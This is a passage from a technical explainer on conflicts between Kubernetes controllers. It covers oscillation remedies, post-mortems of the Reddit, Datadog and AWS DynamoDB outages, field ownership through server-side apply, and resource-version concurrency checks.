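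Kivi also found two previously unidentified defects, both in the descheduler. One caused the loop of the ten pods. The other involved a rule against running several copies of a service on one node. The descheduler counted full nodes as places where the extra copies could go, so it evicted pods that had nowhere else to run. Engineers had already discussed both failures, but only as configuration problems.

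A cluster may still fail even if Kivi finds nothing. Kivi stops searching at 6 nodes and 6 pods per node, twice the largest values the test cases required. Liu and colleagues based this limit on the same eight cases they used to evaluate the tool, so their results provide little evidence of how often an unfamiliar failure would need a larger cluster. They expect some to need one, such as failures that depend on proportions, because losing one node matters much more in a cluster of three than in a cluster of fifty. The published version also has no model of the vertical autoscaler, so someone would have to write one before Kivi could find the increase from 10 pods to 28.

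Other tools examine controllers one at a time. Sieve tests a controller's real code. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* reports that Sieve found 46 bugs, of which other engineers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22, and that 3.5% of its alarms were false. Anvil, from Sun and colleagues, proves that a controller is correct in the sense given earlier. The proof allows any number of crashes and other faults as long as they eventually stop, but two autoscalers with incompatible targets would break its assumptions about other controllers. Kivi doesn't test real code or provide such a proof, but it can check several controllers and their settings together.

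Later work has continued to address timing. *Garen* presents a system that makes each reconciliation atomic, so it takes effect as a whole or not at all. This should help when controllers crash or collide partway through a change. But the two autoscalers in the table would keep scaling up, because each of their changes is already complete and, taken alone, correct.

### Damping

The usual remedies for oscillation make controllers respond less strongly, respond later, or respond to different signals. Engineers call the first two damping. These remedies work well against interference, but in a goal conflict they tend to slow the cycle or settle it in favour of one controller.

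With a tolerance band, a controller ignores small errors, which Kubernetes (2025) describes as a form of hysteresis. Engineers can now change the default band of 10% for each horizontal autoscaler, with separate values for adding and removing pods. In the example of the two autoscalers, a band of 25% for adding pods would stop the climb, because 87% is about 24% above the target of 70%. But the service would then run at 87% indefinitely, so the band would end the conflict by giving up the horizontal autoscaler's goal, even though the configured target would still be 70%. Narrowing a band can start a climb. With a target of 80%, the two autoscalers rest under the default tolerance, but they start to climb if someone reduces it to 5% for more precise control.

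Waiting periods prevent a controller from reversing itself too soon. The horizontal autoscaler's five-minute wait applies only when it removes pods, so it doesn't limit a climb. In the first example, where the total swung between 4 and 16, this wait would slow the cycle but not end it, because two controllers that wait equally long still act together. If both waited this way and checked every 15 seconds, they would go up to 16 pods, stay there for about five minutes, drop to 4 together and go back up at the next check. The service would be short of pods for only 15 seconds in every five minutes or so, but it would run six unneeded pods the rest of the time.

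Limiting the size of each step makes the swings smaller. If each of the two controllers may add or remove only one pod per round, a total of 4 goes to 6, 8 and then 10, and stops. Starting from 5, it goes to 7 and 9, then alternates between 11 and 9, staying one pod away from the target of 10. A 10% tolerance would let both controllers stop at 9, which is a good reason to use the two remedies together. Step limits also slow the response when demand really does jump. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the proposal behind the autoscaler's speed settings, includes a configuration for services that have to grow as fast as possible, from 1 pod to 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive minutes.

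Gardener recommends running the two autoscalers at different speeds, so that the horizontal one handles short-term changes in load and the vertical one follows long-term trends. This keeps them from reacting to the same brief peak. If their targets are incompatible, however, it only slows the increase in pods. If the vertical autoscaler adjusted requests once a day, the service would go from 10 pods to 22 in three days instead of a few minutes, and people would be less likely to notice the cause.

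Using separate metrics removes the connection between the two autoscalers. *Known limitations* allows the vertical autoscaler to manage memory while the horizontal one follows processor use or a measure such as requests per second. In the worked example, each pod's processor request would then stay at one core, use would stay at 70%, and the service would keep its 10 pods. Someone has to configure this, because the vertical autoscaler manages both processor time and memory by default. The horizontal autoscaler can also follow the amount of processor time that pods use, rather than a percentage of their request. A target of 0.7 cores per pod gives 10 pods whatever the vertical autoscaler does to the requests, so by this arithmetic the loop disappears, although the official advice still rules out sharing the resource. For users who need both kinds of scaling, Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*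 instead recommends replacing the pair with a single autoscaler that handles both.

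## How have automated systems undone each other's work in real outages?

Engineers usually have time to notice a loop. But in the three outages described here, a single reversal or deletion cut users off before anyone understood what was happening. Reddit went down in August 2016, the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023, and a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. Most of the programs involved were not Kubernetes controllers but worked in much the same way.

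### Reddit: the autoscaler that came back on

Reddit ran its servers on AWS and had written its own autoscaler, which adjusted the number of servers to demand and replaced any that had died. The autoscaler checked which servers were alive by reading ZooKeeper, the coordination service mentioned earlier. A small program on each server registered that server in ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated any server without an entry as unhealthy.

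On 11 August 2016, Reddit engineers were moving ZooKeeper to a new network. *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a talk by Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, describes their plan. They would start a new ZooKeeper cluster, stop the autoscaler so that it couldn't interfere, and point the servers at the new cluster. Then they would point the autoscaler there too and restart it.

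About a third of the servers had moved when Puppet, a tool that keeps machines in line with a written configuration, made its half-hourly run. The configuration still specified a running autoscaler, so Puppet started it. The autoscaler was still reading the old ZooKeeper cluster, where the servers that had moved looked dead, so it terminated them. This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's own post, quoted in BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in a university's incident database.

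The engineers had stopped the autoscaler by hand, so Puppet had no record that it should stay off. The autoscaler had no information about the migration, and a missing entry was enough for it to terminate a server. None of these steps counted as an error, because Puppet had restarted a stopped service and the autoscaler had sent AWS valid requests to remove servers.

The autoscaler then began creating new servers, which was enough to restore those that ran the website's code. But it had also terminated caching servers, which hold copies of frequently used data in memory. Their replacements started empty, and the databases behind them could not handle the extra requests. By BYU-SE's account, the site was down for an hour and a half and slow for about another hour and a half.

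Other accounts of the outage differ. The Register's *Reddit explains outage* (2016) reported that the package manager had switched ZooKeeper back on, but did not mention the autoscaler. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from a book on reliable software, says the autoscaler shut down nearly every machine. Williams's figure of about a third is more plausible because it matches the share of servers that had moved. BYU-SE dates the outage to 2017, but news reports from that week, including The Next Web's *Reddit is down so expect a population boom in about 9 months* (2016), show that it happened in 2016.

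Williams concluded that a program able to terminate servers should first check how many it is about to terminate. The autoscaler that Reddit was building at the time of the talk does not act on a large number at once. If the autoscaler running during the outage had terminated only 1% of the servers per minute, the same damage would have taken more than half an hour, and someone could have stopped it. Williams also suggested putting an exit command at the top of that autoscaler's script, which would have made it quit as soon as Puppet started it.

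### Datadog: the rules that networkd deleted

The Datadog outage goes back to a change in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. Its networkd component manages network settings, including routing rules, an ordered list that determines which route a packet takes. Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, traces the change to December 2020, when systemd's developers made networkd delete every rule it did not recognize each time it started. Five months later they added a setting to turn this off, but left deletion on by default. In *network*, the note accompanying the setting, Watanabe explains that people may want to manage these rules with other tools.

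Datadog was using such a tool, Cilium, to connect pods on its Kubernetes nodes to the network. On AWS and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, traffic from pods had to leave through a second network interface, so Cilium wrote a rule for each pod to send its traffic there. On every cloud, Cilium also moved the "local" rule, which makes a machine accept packets addressed to itself. It removed the original from the top of the rule list and put a copy lower down to make room for its own rules.

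The two programs ran on the same machines for months without trouble. When a machine booted, networkd started first, Cilium wrote its rules afterwards, and networkd did not check the list again. Lê-Quôc (2023) points out in Datadog's first report, *2023-03-08 Incident*, that new and rebooted nodes both worked, so no obvious test would have exposed the problem.

To catch the conflict, a test would have had to restart networkd on a running node. On 7 March 2023, Ubuntu, the version of Linux that Datadog used, released a security patch for systemd. Datadog's machines still installed such patches automatically between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC each day. The next morning, the patch restarted networkd across the fleet, and networkd deleted Cilium's rules.

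In Bernaille's example, a list of seven rules shrank to two. On AWS and Azure, traffic from pods then left through the wrong interface, and the cloud's network dropped it. The missing local rule did more damage because the node sent packets addressed to it back out instead of accepting them, so the whole machine lost its connection. More than 60% of Datadog's machines went offline.

The original local rule would probably have survived, because networkd does not remove rules marked as the kernel's own. Cilium's copy did not have this protection. Cilium had moved the rule to support a feature that Datadog's setup did not use, but it had no setting to leave the rule where it was.

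Networkd's goal was to make the routing rules match its own configuration files, which did not mention Cilium. Cilium's goal was to keep pods connected, and it had installed the rules for that when the node started. Networkd normally deleted rules it did not recognise, so there was no failure for it to report. Datadog's monitoring raised an alarm within three minutes, but only about the effects. Identifying the automatic update as the trigger took about five hours, according to *The World Blew Up But We're All Okay*, Bernaille and de Vesine's talk on the company's response.

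Datadog had taken precautions against a global failure. It normally introduced changes one cluster at a time, with a week to a month between steps, and its regions had no direct network connections to each other. The automatic updates bypassed this gradual process and had the same default schedule everywhere.

### When replacement makes recovery harder

Datadog's machines on Google Cloud and Azure kept running without a network, and engineers could repair them with a restart. On AWS, another controller acted first, replacing machines it found unreachable. By 08:00 it had terminated about 60% of the machines in Datadog's large AWS region, tens of thousands in all.

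This repair worked well for web servers, which were back within minutes. But Datadog also kept databases and other data systems on the machines' local disks, and terminating a machine destroyed its disk. According to Bernaille and de Vesine, hundreds of these systems lost data or lost the majority of members they needed to operate. The health check could not distinguish a ruined machine from an intact one that was missing routing rules. Datadog's engineers also misjudged the situation, at first thinking Google Cloud and Azure were in worse shape.

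Creating so many machines at once caused another problem, described in Bernaille's second *2023-03-08 incident* article (2023). Each new node needed a network interface from AWS before it could run pods, and AWS limits how fast a customer can request these interfaces. In Datadog's three largest AWS clusters, the Cilium component responsible for these requests retried about every 8 milliseconds because a bug let it bypass its own limit. AWS rejected more than 99% of the requests.

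Meanwhile the cluster autoscaler, which adds nodes when pods have no node to run on, detected thousands of waiting pods. It added nodes until each of the three clusters reached its maximum of 6,000. Those nodes needed interfaces too, which made the shortage worse. Engineers turned the autoscaler off at 12:20 and began deleting nodes that had never become usable. AWS raised the limit that afternoon, and the three clusters recovered at about 15:15.

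Automatic replacement was still faster than manual restarts for much of the system. Most of the other AWS clusters had their capacity back by 08:30, while engineers restarting machines in the European region, which ran on Google Cloud, finished at 12:05. Automatic replacement mainly harmed services that kept data locally and clusters large enough to hit AWS's limits.

Datadog disabled the automatic update channel and set networkd to leave other programs' routes alone. Within days, Cilium's developers prevented systemd from removing Cilium's rules. But the default that started the outage is still in place. Pro Custodibus' *Missing Policy Routing Rules on Linux* (2026) describes networkd deleting another program's rules in the same way and explains how to turn this off.

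### AWS: a check that went out of date

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs look up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, to get the address of a machine that can take their requests. The list of addresses changes constantly, so AWS updates it automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called Enactors then apply the plans. All three do the same work in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails.

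Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in use. It then applied the plan to DynamoDB's DNS names one at a time. It needed a lock for each name, which kept other Enactors from changing that name at the same time. If the lock was already taken, the Enactor waited and tried again.

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains what was unusual on the night of 19 October 2025. Normally the Enactors lose the contest for the lock about equally often, but this time one of them lost several times in a row and fell far behind. With the plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, and the two Enactors labelled A and B, the sequence was roughly this:

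1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts work.
2. A keeps losing the lock. The Planner produces many more plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 to every name.
3. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. B has finished applying its plan and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145. One of them is plan 110.
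5. DynamoDB's main name now has no addresses.

A's check was correct when A made it, but it was out of date by step 3. A had acted on a stale read, a value that had changed since A read it. The lock could not prevent this because it controlled only which Enactor could write, not whether its plan was still current. If A had repeated the check while holding the lock, it would have found plan 145 and stopped. Version checks and fencing tokens, covered later, make this kind of check part of the write.

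The clean-up had a similar flaw. It treated old plans as unneeded, which was normally correct. If it had first checked whether any DNS name still pointed to the plan, the database would have stayed reachable through old but mostly usable addresses.

At first, nothing registered as a failure. A had applied a plan and B had deleted old records, both as designed. Even a program that looked up DynamoDB's name got a successful response, though the response contained no addresses.

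The next plan should have repaired the damage, but every further update failed. With each update, the Enactors also saved a reference to the plan then in use, so that engineers could return to it if the new one was bad, and neither change could take effect without the other. No plan was in use, so there was nothing to save, and the code could not handle that case. All three Enactors had this flaw, so none could take over for the others. Many of the engineers' repair tools also depended on the Enactors.

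DynamoDB's domain name lost its IP addresses at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) observes that AWS had added every mechanism involved in the outage to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved reference. Engineers afterwards built and checked a formal model of the system, much as Kivi does for Kubernetes. They found that the original design did not allow the sequence of events that caused the outage. Later code changes had made it possible, so modelling the design at the start would not have caught the problem.

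### Health checks that alternated

The outage continued after DynamoDB's addresses were restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them while the database was down, which delayed the launch of new virtual machines. Once launches resumed, another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver, so new virtual machines started before they could communicate properly.

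The health checker for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, brought some of these new machines into service too early. Its checks on working equipment then alternated between failing and passing. Each failure removed the equipment from DNS, and the next success put it back. The changing results made the problem worse by adding to the health checker's load and delaying its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire location, so even more working capacity went out of service.

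At 9:36 am engineers turned off automatic failover. The healthy equipment came back into use and the connection errors stopped. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 pm, after the new machines had recovered.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race between them. By 28 October the fix was in every region and the automation was running again. AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. For the system that delivers network settings, it announced a better limit on new work, based on the length of the system's queue.

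A limit on removals is similar to Reddit's check on mass terminations. It works even when nobody has anticipated the particular mistake, but it slows the response to a real mass failure. At Datadog, such a limit on AWS would have saved many local disks but left web servers offline until someone restarted them. It would not have protected DynamoDB's name from the clean-up, which removed every address by deleting a single plan. A rule against leaving the name with no addresses would have been more useful there.

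Howard also raised the possibility of producing fewer plans. Most plans made routine adjustments that could have waited for hours, and with fewer of them the race would not have come to light. AWS could keep a separate fast path for emergencies, but Howard warned that a path engineers rarely use may not work when they need it.

### Shared goals and unfamiliar state

The AWS Enactors shared the goal of having the newest plan in force everywhere, and that goal was attainable. The failure therefore came from the Enactors interfering with each other's work rather than from conflicting goals, and fixing the timing was enough.

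At Datadog, the goals conflicted because networkd's desired list of rules excluded Cilium's rules by default, while Cilium's desired list included them. In the controller fights described earlier, a conflict like this caused constant rewriting. Here, networkd enforced its goal only when it started, so the usual starting order hid the conflict. Datadog ended the conflict by changing networkd's goal.

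Reddit's outage involved both goal conflict and interference. Puppet and the engineers had conflicting goals during the migration, since Puppet's configuration required the autoscaler to be running and the engineers wanted it stopped. Puppet silently overrode them. The engineers and the autoscaler only interfered with each other, because both had the goal of keeping healthy servers running. If the autoscaler had started after someone pointed it at the new ZooKeeper cluster, it would have left those servers running.

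Puppet and networkd both treated a state that was missing from their own configuration as an error to correct. This design helps when, for example, an engineer deletes a rule from networkd's files and restarts it, because the old rule may still be active on the machine and networkd should remove it. But a program that keeps no record of which rules it created can't tell its own old rules from another program's, so it has to delete both or keep both. Networkd's developers chose deletion and made an exception for rules that carry the kernel's mark. To be kept, Cilium's rules needed a similar mark and a version of networkd that respected it.

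### What three cases say about frequency

These three outages show that such failures can happen at large, experienced companies and can disable most of a service. We can't estimate from them how often such failures happen, because all three are well known for their severity and for the unusual detail in which the companies explained them. An estimate would also require a count of the times nothing went wrong. For example, Puppet ran on Reddit's autoscaler server every half hour, or about 17,500 times a year, and most of those runs presumably did no harm.

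*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examined 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and AWS, and attributed 11 of them, or 20%, to interactions between systems that each behaved according to their own specifications. In one case at Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported that a user-identification system was using no resources. A quota system treated the zero as the expected load and cut that system's quota, which caused an outage that also affected YouTube and Gmail. As at Reddit, a program acted on missing information as if it were a fact about the system it managed.

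The 20% is a share of reported incidents, and cloud providers usually report only the most severe. Even if the 55 reports were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. Tang and colleagues also had to rely on their own judgement where the reports gave little detail. Their category does not exactly match this section's cases. It would include Datadog's outage, but probably not the race at AWS, where the Enactors were copies of one defective program.

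*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) searched a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports for terms related to automation and analysed 189 of them. People had to step in to resolve 75% of these incidents, as they did in all three outages described here. That figure probably overstates how often people need to intervene, because problems that automation fixes by itself are less likely to be reported.

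Many outages can't be used as evidence because too little is known publicly about what failed. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine outages that made the news within a week in November 2026, and several had no public details of the failure. One that was explained happened at Workday, a business software company, where services at a disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases.

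Outage reports also leave out conflicts that have not yet caused harm. Datadog began moving its production machines to the affected version of Ubuntu in November 2022, and by March more than 90% of them were running it. For up to four months, a growing share of the fleet had the conflict between networkd and Cilium, but no incident count would have included it.

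## How does ownership decide who may change what?

One way to prevent these failures is to record which program is responsible for what, so that other programs don't change it. Networkd kept no record of which routing rules it had created, so it couldn't leave Cilium's in place. Kubernetes keeps ownership records at two levels. An object such as a pod can identify the controller that manages it as a whole, and each object also lists which program manages each of its fields.

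### One owner for each pod

Early controllers found their pods by label. A label is a short tag such as "app: shop", and a ReplicaSet's selector specifies which labels its pods carry. Users could create two controllers with overlapping selectors.

Suppose a ReplicaSet and a ReplicationController, an older kind of object that does the same job, both select pods labeled "app: shop". The ReplicaSet has a target of 3 pods, and the ReplicationController has a target of 5. When three pods are running, the ReplicationController creates two more. The ReplicaSet then counts five and deletes two, and the cycle repeats. If both targets were 3, this cycle wouldn't happen, but each controller would count the same three pods as its own, and the cluster would run three pods instead of six.

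In *ControllerRef proposal*, first drafted in May 2016, the developer gmarek blamed such fights for "exploding memory" in the program that runs Kubernetes' built-in controllers. By February 2017, gmarek and enisoc had added, in a longer *ControllerRef proposal*, that the fights could make commands hang. A controller that creates a pod waits for a notice that the pod exists, but if selectors overlapped, the notice could go to the other controller. Some controllers avoided this by always sending the notice to the oldest matching controller, but that method failed when the two were of different types.

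The proposal builds on owner references, which are entries in an object that point to the objects it belongs to. According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, each reference holds the owner's name and a unique ID. The proposal lets one of these references carry a mark for the managing controller, and the API server rejects any update that would mark a second. Controllers then follow three rules, which gmarek and enisoc call the Three Laws of Controllers:

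1. **Take ownership.** A controller adds its reference to every object it creates. It may also claim an existing object that has no managing owner.
2. **Don't interfere.** A controller does not edit, scale or delete an object that it does not own, except to claim it under the first rule.
3. **Don't share.** A controller does not count another controller's objects towards its own target.

Under these rules, the ReplicaSet runs its three pods and the ReplicationController runs its five, so they no longer conflict. The cluster now has eight pods, which may surprise whoever set the targets. This is why the proposal warned that clusters with overlapping selectors might create extra objects after the upgrade.

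A pod without a managing owner is an orphan, and any controller whose selector matches it may try to adopt it. If two try at once, the first to write its owner reference gets the pod, and the API server rejects the other's write. If someone changes a pod's labels so that they no longer match, the controller removes its reference and stops counting the pod, so it creates a replacement. A controller that is being deleted must not adopt pods, because it might reclaim those its deletion had just released.

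A level-based controller works from the current state of the cluster, but if a pod matches two selectors, that state doesn't show which controller created it. If the controllers had kept that information only in memory, a crash would have erased it, and after the restart they would have divided the pods again, perhaps differently. So gmarek and enisoc stored the owner in the pod object, where controllers that run as separate programs, including those from outside developers, can all read it. In the proposal, they also considered and rejected a central component to assign owners, partly because it would have had to handle every kind of object that anyone might invent.

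Overlapping selectors were still a mistake under the new rules, but a less destructive one. Some objects belong together, such as the pods of a StatefulSet, which may hold parts of one database. If their owner disappears and two controllers race to adopt them, each may get some of the pods, and the application can lose data. A StatefulSet therefore adopts only pods whose names fit its own naming pattern, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

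The API server enforces the limit of one managing owner but leaves the three laws to the controllers. An owner reference also points to an object, such as a ReplicaSet, not to the program that acts for it, which matters when two copies of the same program are running. By default, the Prometheus Operator, a controller that manages monitoring software, tries to manage all its objects across the cluster. Prometheus Operator's *Controller-ID Proposal* considered using owner references to keep copies of the operator apart but concluded that they did not directly address the problem.

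### An owner for each field

A single owner suits a pod better than a Deployment, which both people and programs have good reason to change. An engineer chooses the software version, the autoscaler sets the number of pods, and the Deployment controller reports the status.

For years, engineers usually submitted files with kubectl apply, a command that worked out the changes on their own machines. It compared the new file with the live object and with a copy of the last file applied, but that copy didn't record changes made by other means. *KEP-555* (2018), Kubernetes' design proposal for a replacement, lists "Alice applies something, then Bob applies something: surprise!" among the surprises this caused.

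The replacement, server-side apply, moved this work to the API server and became stable in 2021. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes what happens to a request:

1. The client sends only the fields it has a value for, together with a name for itself, such as "kubectl". This name identifies it as a field manager.
2. The API server looks up the current manager of each field in the request.
3. If no other manager has claimed a field, the server sets it and records the client as its manager. If another manager has already set the same value, the two share the field. If another manager has set a different value, there is a conflict. The server then refuses the whole request and reports which field caused the conflict and who manages it.
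4. If the client applied a field last time and has now left it out, it gives up its claim. If nobody else manages the field, the server deletes it or resets it to its default.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) shows how the record changes. An engineer creates a Deployment with three pods through server-side apply, then raises the number to five with an ordinary patch, which is also how the autoscaler writes. Leaving out the entries for status, the record looks like this:

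| | Manager | Operation | Fields it manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (3 pods) | kubectl | Apply | replicas, selector, template |
| After (5 pods) | kubectl | Apply | selector, template |
| | kubectl-patch | Update | replicas |

Each entry also has a timestamp. The record names the fields but doesn't store the values that managers asked for, so once kubectl-patch takes over the replicas field, nothing in the record shows that kubectl had set it to 3.

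The patch in this example changed a field that kubectl managed, and the API server accepted it without an error. The server checks for conflicts only when a request uses server-side apply. Ordinary updates and patches skip this check and take ownership of whatever they change. A tool that uses server-side apply can therefore still have its fields overwritten by one that doesn't, and many tools still don't. kubectl apply uses the older method by default. Helm, a popular tool for installing packaged applications, switched to server-side apply in version 4, released in November 2025, but only for new installations.

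The project estimates that the records can also make up as much as 60% of an object's size. Kubectl hides them by default.

### Sharing, giving up and forcing

A client that runs into a conflict has three options. It can give up the field by leaving it out of its next request. It can become a co-manager by changing its own value to match the live one. Or it can take over the field by repeating the request with a "force" flag, which sets the field to the client's value and removes every other manager's claim to it.

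When managers share a field, its value stays in place until the last of them removes the field from its file. LearnKube had two managers apply the same Deployment with three replicas. The number stayed at 3 when the first manager removed the replicas field, then dropped to 1, the default, when the second removed it too. While both owned the field, neither could have changed the number without a conflict.

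A developer's description of an object determines what counts as one field. In a pod's list of containers, each container can have its own manager. Other lists are "atomic", which means one manager owns the whole list and any change replaces all of it. In object types that outside developers have added, every list is atomic unless the developer marks it otherwise.

One such list holds the domain names on a certificate in cert-manager, a tool that issues certificates for websites. Suppose two teams apply separate files to the same certificate, the first with the shop's domain name and the second with the payment page's. The second team gets a conflict, and if it forces the change, the shop's name disappears. A certificate with both names would satisfy both teams, and they conflict only because ownership is recorded for the list as a whole.

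### Passing the pod count to an autoscaler

Shared ownership makes it possible to transfer a field safely. Suppose an engineer has applied a Deployment with three pods and then turns on an autoscaler. Deleting the replicas value from the file right away would cause the sudden drop to one pod described earlier.

The Kubernetes documentation describes two ways to avoid this. The simple one is to leave the value in the file until applying it produces a conflict. The conflict shows that the autoscaler has written to the field, so the engineer can delete the value. The conflict may take a while to appear, because the autoscaler writes only when the number needs to change.

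An engineer who doesn't want to wait can use a temporary manager. The engineer applies a second file that sets only the replica count, to 3, under a made-up manager name such as "handover-to-hpa". Both managers now own the field, so when the engineer deletes the value from the main file, the temporary manager keeps the count at 3. When the autoscaler later changes the count, it takes over the field, and the API server removes the temporary manager's entry because it has no fields left.

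In both versions, the engineer gives up ownership of the field and the autoscaler acquires it through an ordinary write. The procedure implements the engineer's earlier decision about who should control the number.

### Controllers that always force

Most controllers can't read a conflict message and ask a colleague about it, as a person could. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because they may not be able to resolve those conflicts. Google Open Source's *What is Server-side Apply?* (2021) gives the same advice and adds that each reconciliation loop should use its own manager name.

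The advice works if only one controller treats the field as its own. If controller A forces a field to 3 and controller B forces it to 10, both requests succeed every time. Ownership moves back and forth with the value, and the controllers keep overwriting each other as they did before, although the cluster now keeps a more detailed record of the conflict.

The earlier fight over the number of pods would also continue. Argo CD's design proposal *Server-Side Apply support for ArgoCD* concluded that the first version should force its changes even if there were conflicts. The autoscaler would take ownership of the replicas field with an ordinary write, Argo CD would take it back by force, and the service would be short of pods just as often. Crossplane, whose tools manage infrastructure through Kubernetes, also chose to force changes in its Kubernetes provider.

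Not forcing has a drawback too. Suppose the file in Git contains both the pod count of 3 and a new version of the program with a security fix. Without the flag, the API server would refuse the whole request because of the conflict over the pod count, and the fix would wait until someone resolved that conflict.

### Strimzi: ask first, then force

Strimzi is an operator, a controller built to run one application, in this case the messaging system Kafka. Strimzi's *Kubernetes Server Side Apply* explains why the project wanted field ownership. Some users also ran Kyverno, a policy tool that can add a note to every object in a cluster. Strimzi compared whole objects with its own desired version and removed the note because that version didn't include it. The removal triggered Kyverno, which put the note back.

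This was interference, since an object with Strimzi's settings and Kyverno's note would have met both programs' requirements. Server-side apply fixes this because Strimzi sends only its own fields, Kyverno owns the note, and neither program needs to change the other's fields.

In the design published in January 2026, Strimzi first applies changes to the fields it manages without the force flag. If the API server reports a conflict, Strimzi logs it and repeats the request with force. In the published demonstration, a second manager added its own note to a network service and used force to change one of Strimzi's notes to "this-is-wrong". On its next pass, Strimzi logged a warning with the other manager's name and the field in conflict, then restored its own note and left the added one alone.

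The first attempt doesn't affect the final value, because Strimzi forces the change anyway, but it does produce a warning. If the second manager had been a controller that also forced its value, Strimzi would have logged a similar warning on each pass where it found its value changed. An engineer could spot the fight from those warnings even if it was too slow to reach Config Sync's threshold of five updates a minute. But the warning appears only in Strimzi's log. The other program gets no error when Strimzi reverses its write, which had already succeeded, so for that program the override is still silent.

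The original proposal says that if another party forces the same field, the two "will create a loop of ownership". It expects this to be rare because operators should only deal with their own fields. That is plausible for a note that only Strimzi uses, but less so for the number of pods, which an autoscaler and a budget may both legitimately set.

So far, Strimzi uses the feature only for five kinds of objects that had caused users the most trouble, including network services and configuration objects. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Strimzi, lists it as an early-access feature that is off by default. In January 2026, the Strimzi project planned to turn it on by default in its next release.

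### Who wins is up to the client

A different tool can use the same record to reach the opposite decision. Kluctl deploys applications from files, and its developer explains its rules in Kubernetes' *Live and let live with Kluctl and Server Side Apply* (2022). When the API server reports a conflict, Kluctl checks the name of the other manager for each disputed field. If the name belongs to a tool that people use for manual changes, such as kubectl, Kluctl treats the change as temporary and overwrites it. With any other manager, it leaves the field alone and warns the user, unless someone has told it to overwrite that field. It then resends the request without the fields it left alone, so a dispute over the number of pods doesn't delay a security fix.

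Strimzi would have overwritten most of the changes that Kluctl leaves in place. Both tools get the same information from the API server, but each tool's developers wrote their own rule for which changes take priority.

Kluctl's rule also depends on names that clients choose for themselves. An engineer who wants a manual change to last can run kubectl under another name, such as "admin-override", and Kluctl will leave the change in place. One of LearnKube's examples runs kubectl under the name "helm". This is convenient among colleagues, but the ownership record is reliable only if programs identify themselves accurately.

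The API server decides ownership by timing, regardless of what the controllers are for. An orphaned pod goes to the first controller that claims it, and a disputed field goes to the last one that successfully changes it. Once the autoscaler has set the replicas field to 10, the API server records it as that field's manager, whether the 3 in Git was a firm limit or a placeholder.

### Loops between separate owners

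Ownership can't stop a loop in which each controller changes only the fields it owns. In the earlier example, the horizontal and vertical autoscalers that kept adding pods would each have managed a separate field, without any conflict. The loop arose from a percentage that depended on both fields, and the API server does not track who manages a percentage.

The ten pods that the descheduler kept evicting also had an owner. Their ReplicaSet managed them from creation to eviction and correctly replaced each one that was evicted. The rule against interfering is meant for controllers that manage collections of objects. Applied to the descheduler, it would forbid evicting these pods, and evicting pods is the descheduler's only purpose.

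Ownership ends one of the earlier loops, but with the wrong number of pods. When two controllers with a Deployment each aimed for a combined total of 10, the total swung between 4 and 16. If both followed the third law and kept their target, each would count only its own pods, raise its Deployment to 10 and stop, leaving the cluster with 20. To get 10, someone would have to divide the target between the controllers, perhaps five each, and change the division whenever one Deployment needed more than its share.

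## How do version checks and leases stop two actors colliding in time?

Two controllers can collide by saving the same object at the same moment, even when every field has an agreed owner. Kubernetes deals with this by checking the object's version when a controller writes to it. Two copies of one controller can also collide, because they do the same job and claim the same fields. Kubernetes handles this with a lease, a time-limited claim to be the only active copy.

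### Two controllers read version 41

Every object has a resource version, which Kubernetes' *API Overview* defines as the object's version in the underlying data store. A controller that updates an object sends back the version it read, and the API server compares that with the stored one. According to the engineering site support.tools, the server accepts the update and assigns a new version if the two match, and otherwise returns a conflict error.

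Suppose a Deployment is at version 41 and runs release 1.0 of a shop's software. Controller A is about to move it to release 1.1, and controller B is about to add a label for the accounts department.

1. Both controllers read version 41.
2. A sends back the whole object with release 1.1. The stored version is still 41, so the server accepts the update and the object becomes version 42.
3. B sends back its own copy with the new label. This copy still contains release 1.0 and is marked as version 41, so the server refuses it.
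4. B reads version 42, adds its label and tries again. The object becomes version 43, with both changes.

Without the check, step 3 would have put release 1.0 back, and A would have received no error. Programmers call this a lost update. (Real version numbers are larger and have gaps, because the data store uses one counter for all objects.)

This method is called optimistic concurrency control. Each controller works without locking the object and retries if the object has changed in the meantime. This adds little overhead when collisions are rare. On an object that changes often, a slow controller's writes can be rejected repeatedly, as the ZooKeeper controller's could be when it competed with the StatefulSet controller.

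A client can also skip the check by sending a patch without a resource version. D2iQ's *Conflict Resolution*, an engineering article on server-side apply, points out that such patches still compete. If A and B had each patched their own field, neither would have lost anything. But suppose two scripts each read a count of 4 pods and try to add two. Both send a patch that sets the count to 6, and two of the intended eight pods never appear. If each patch included a version, the server would refuse the second, and the script that sent it would read 6 and write 8.

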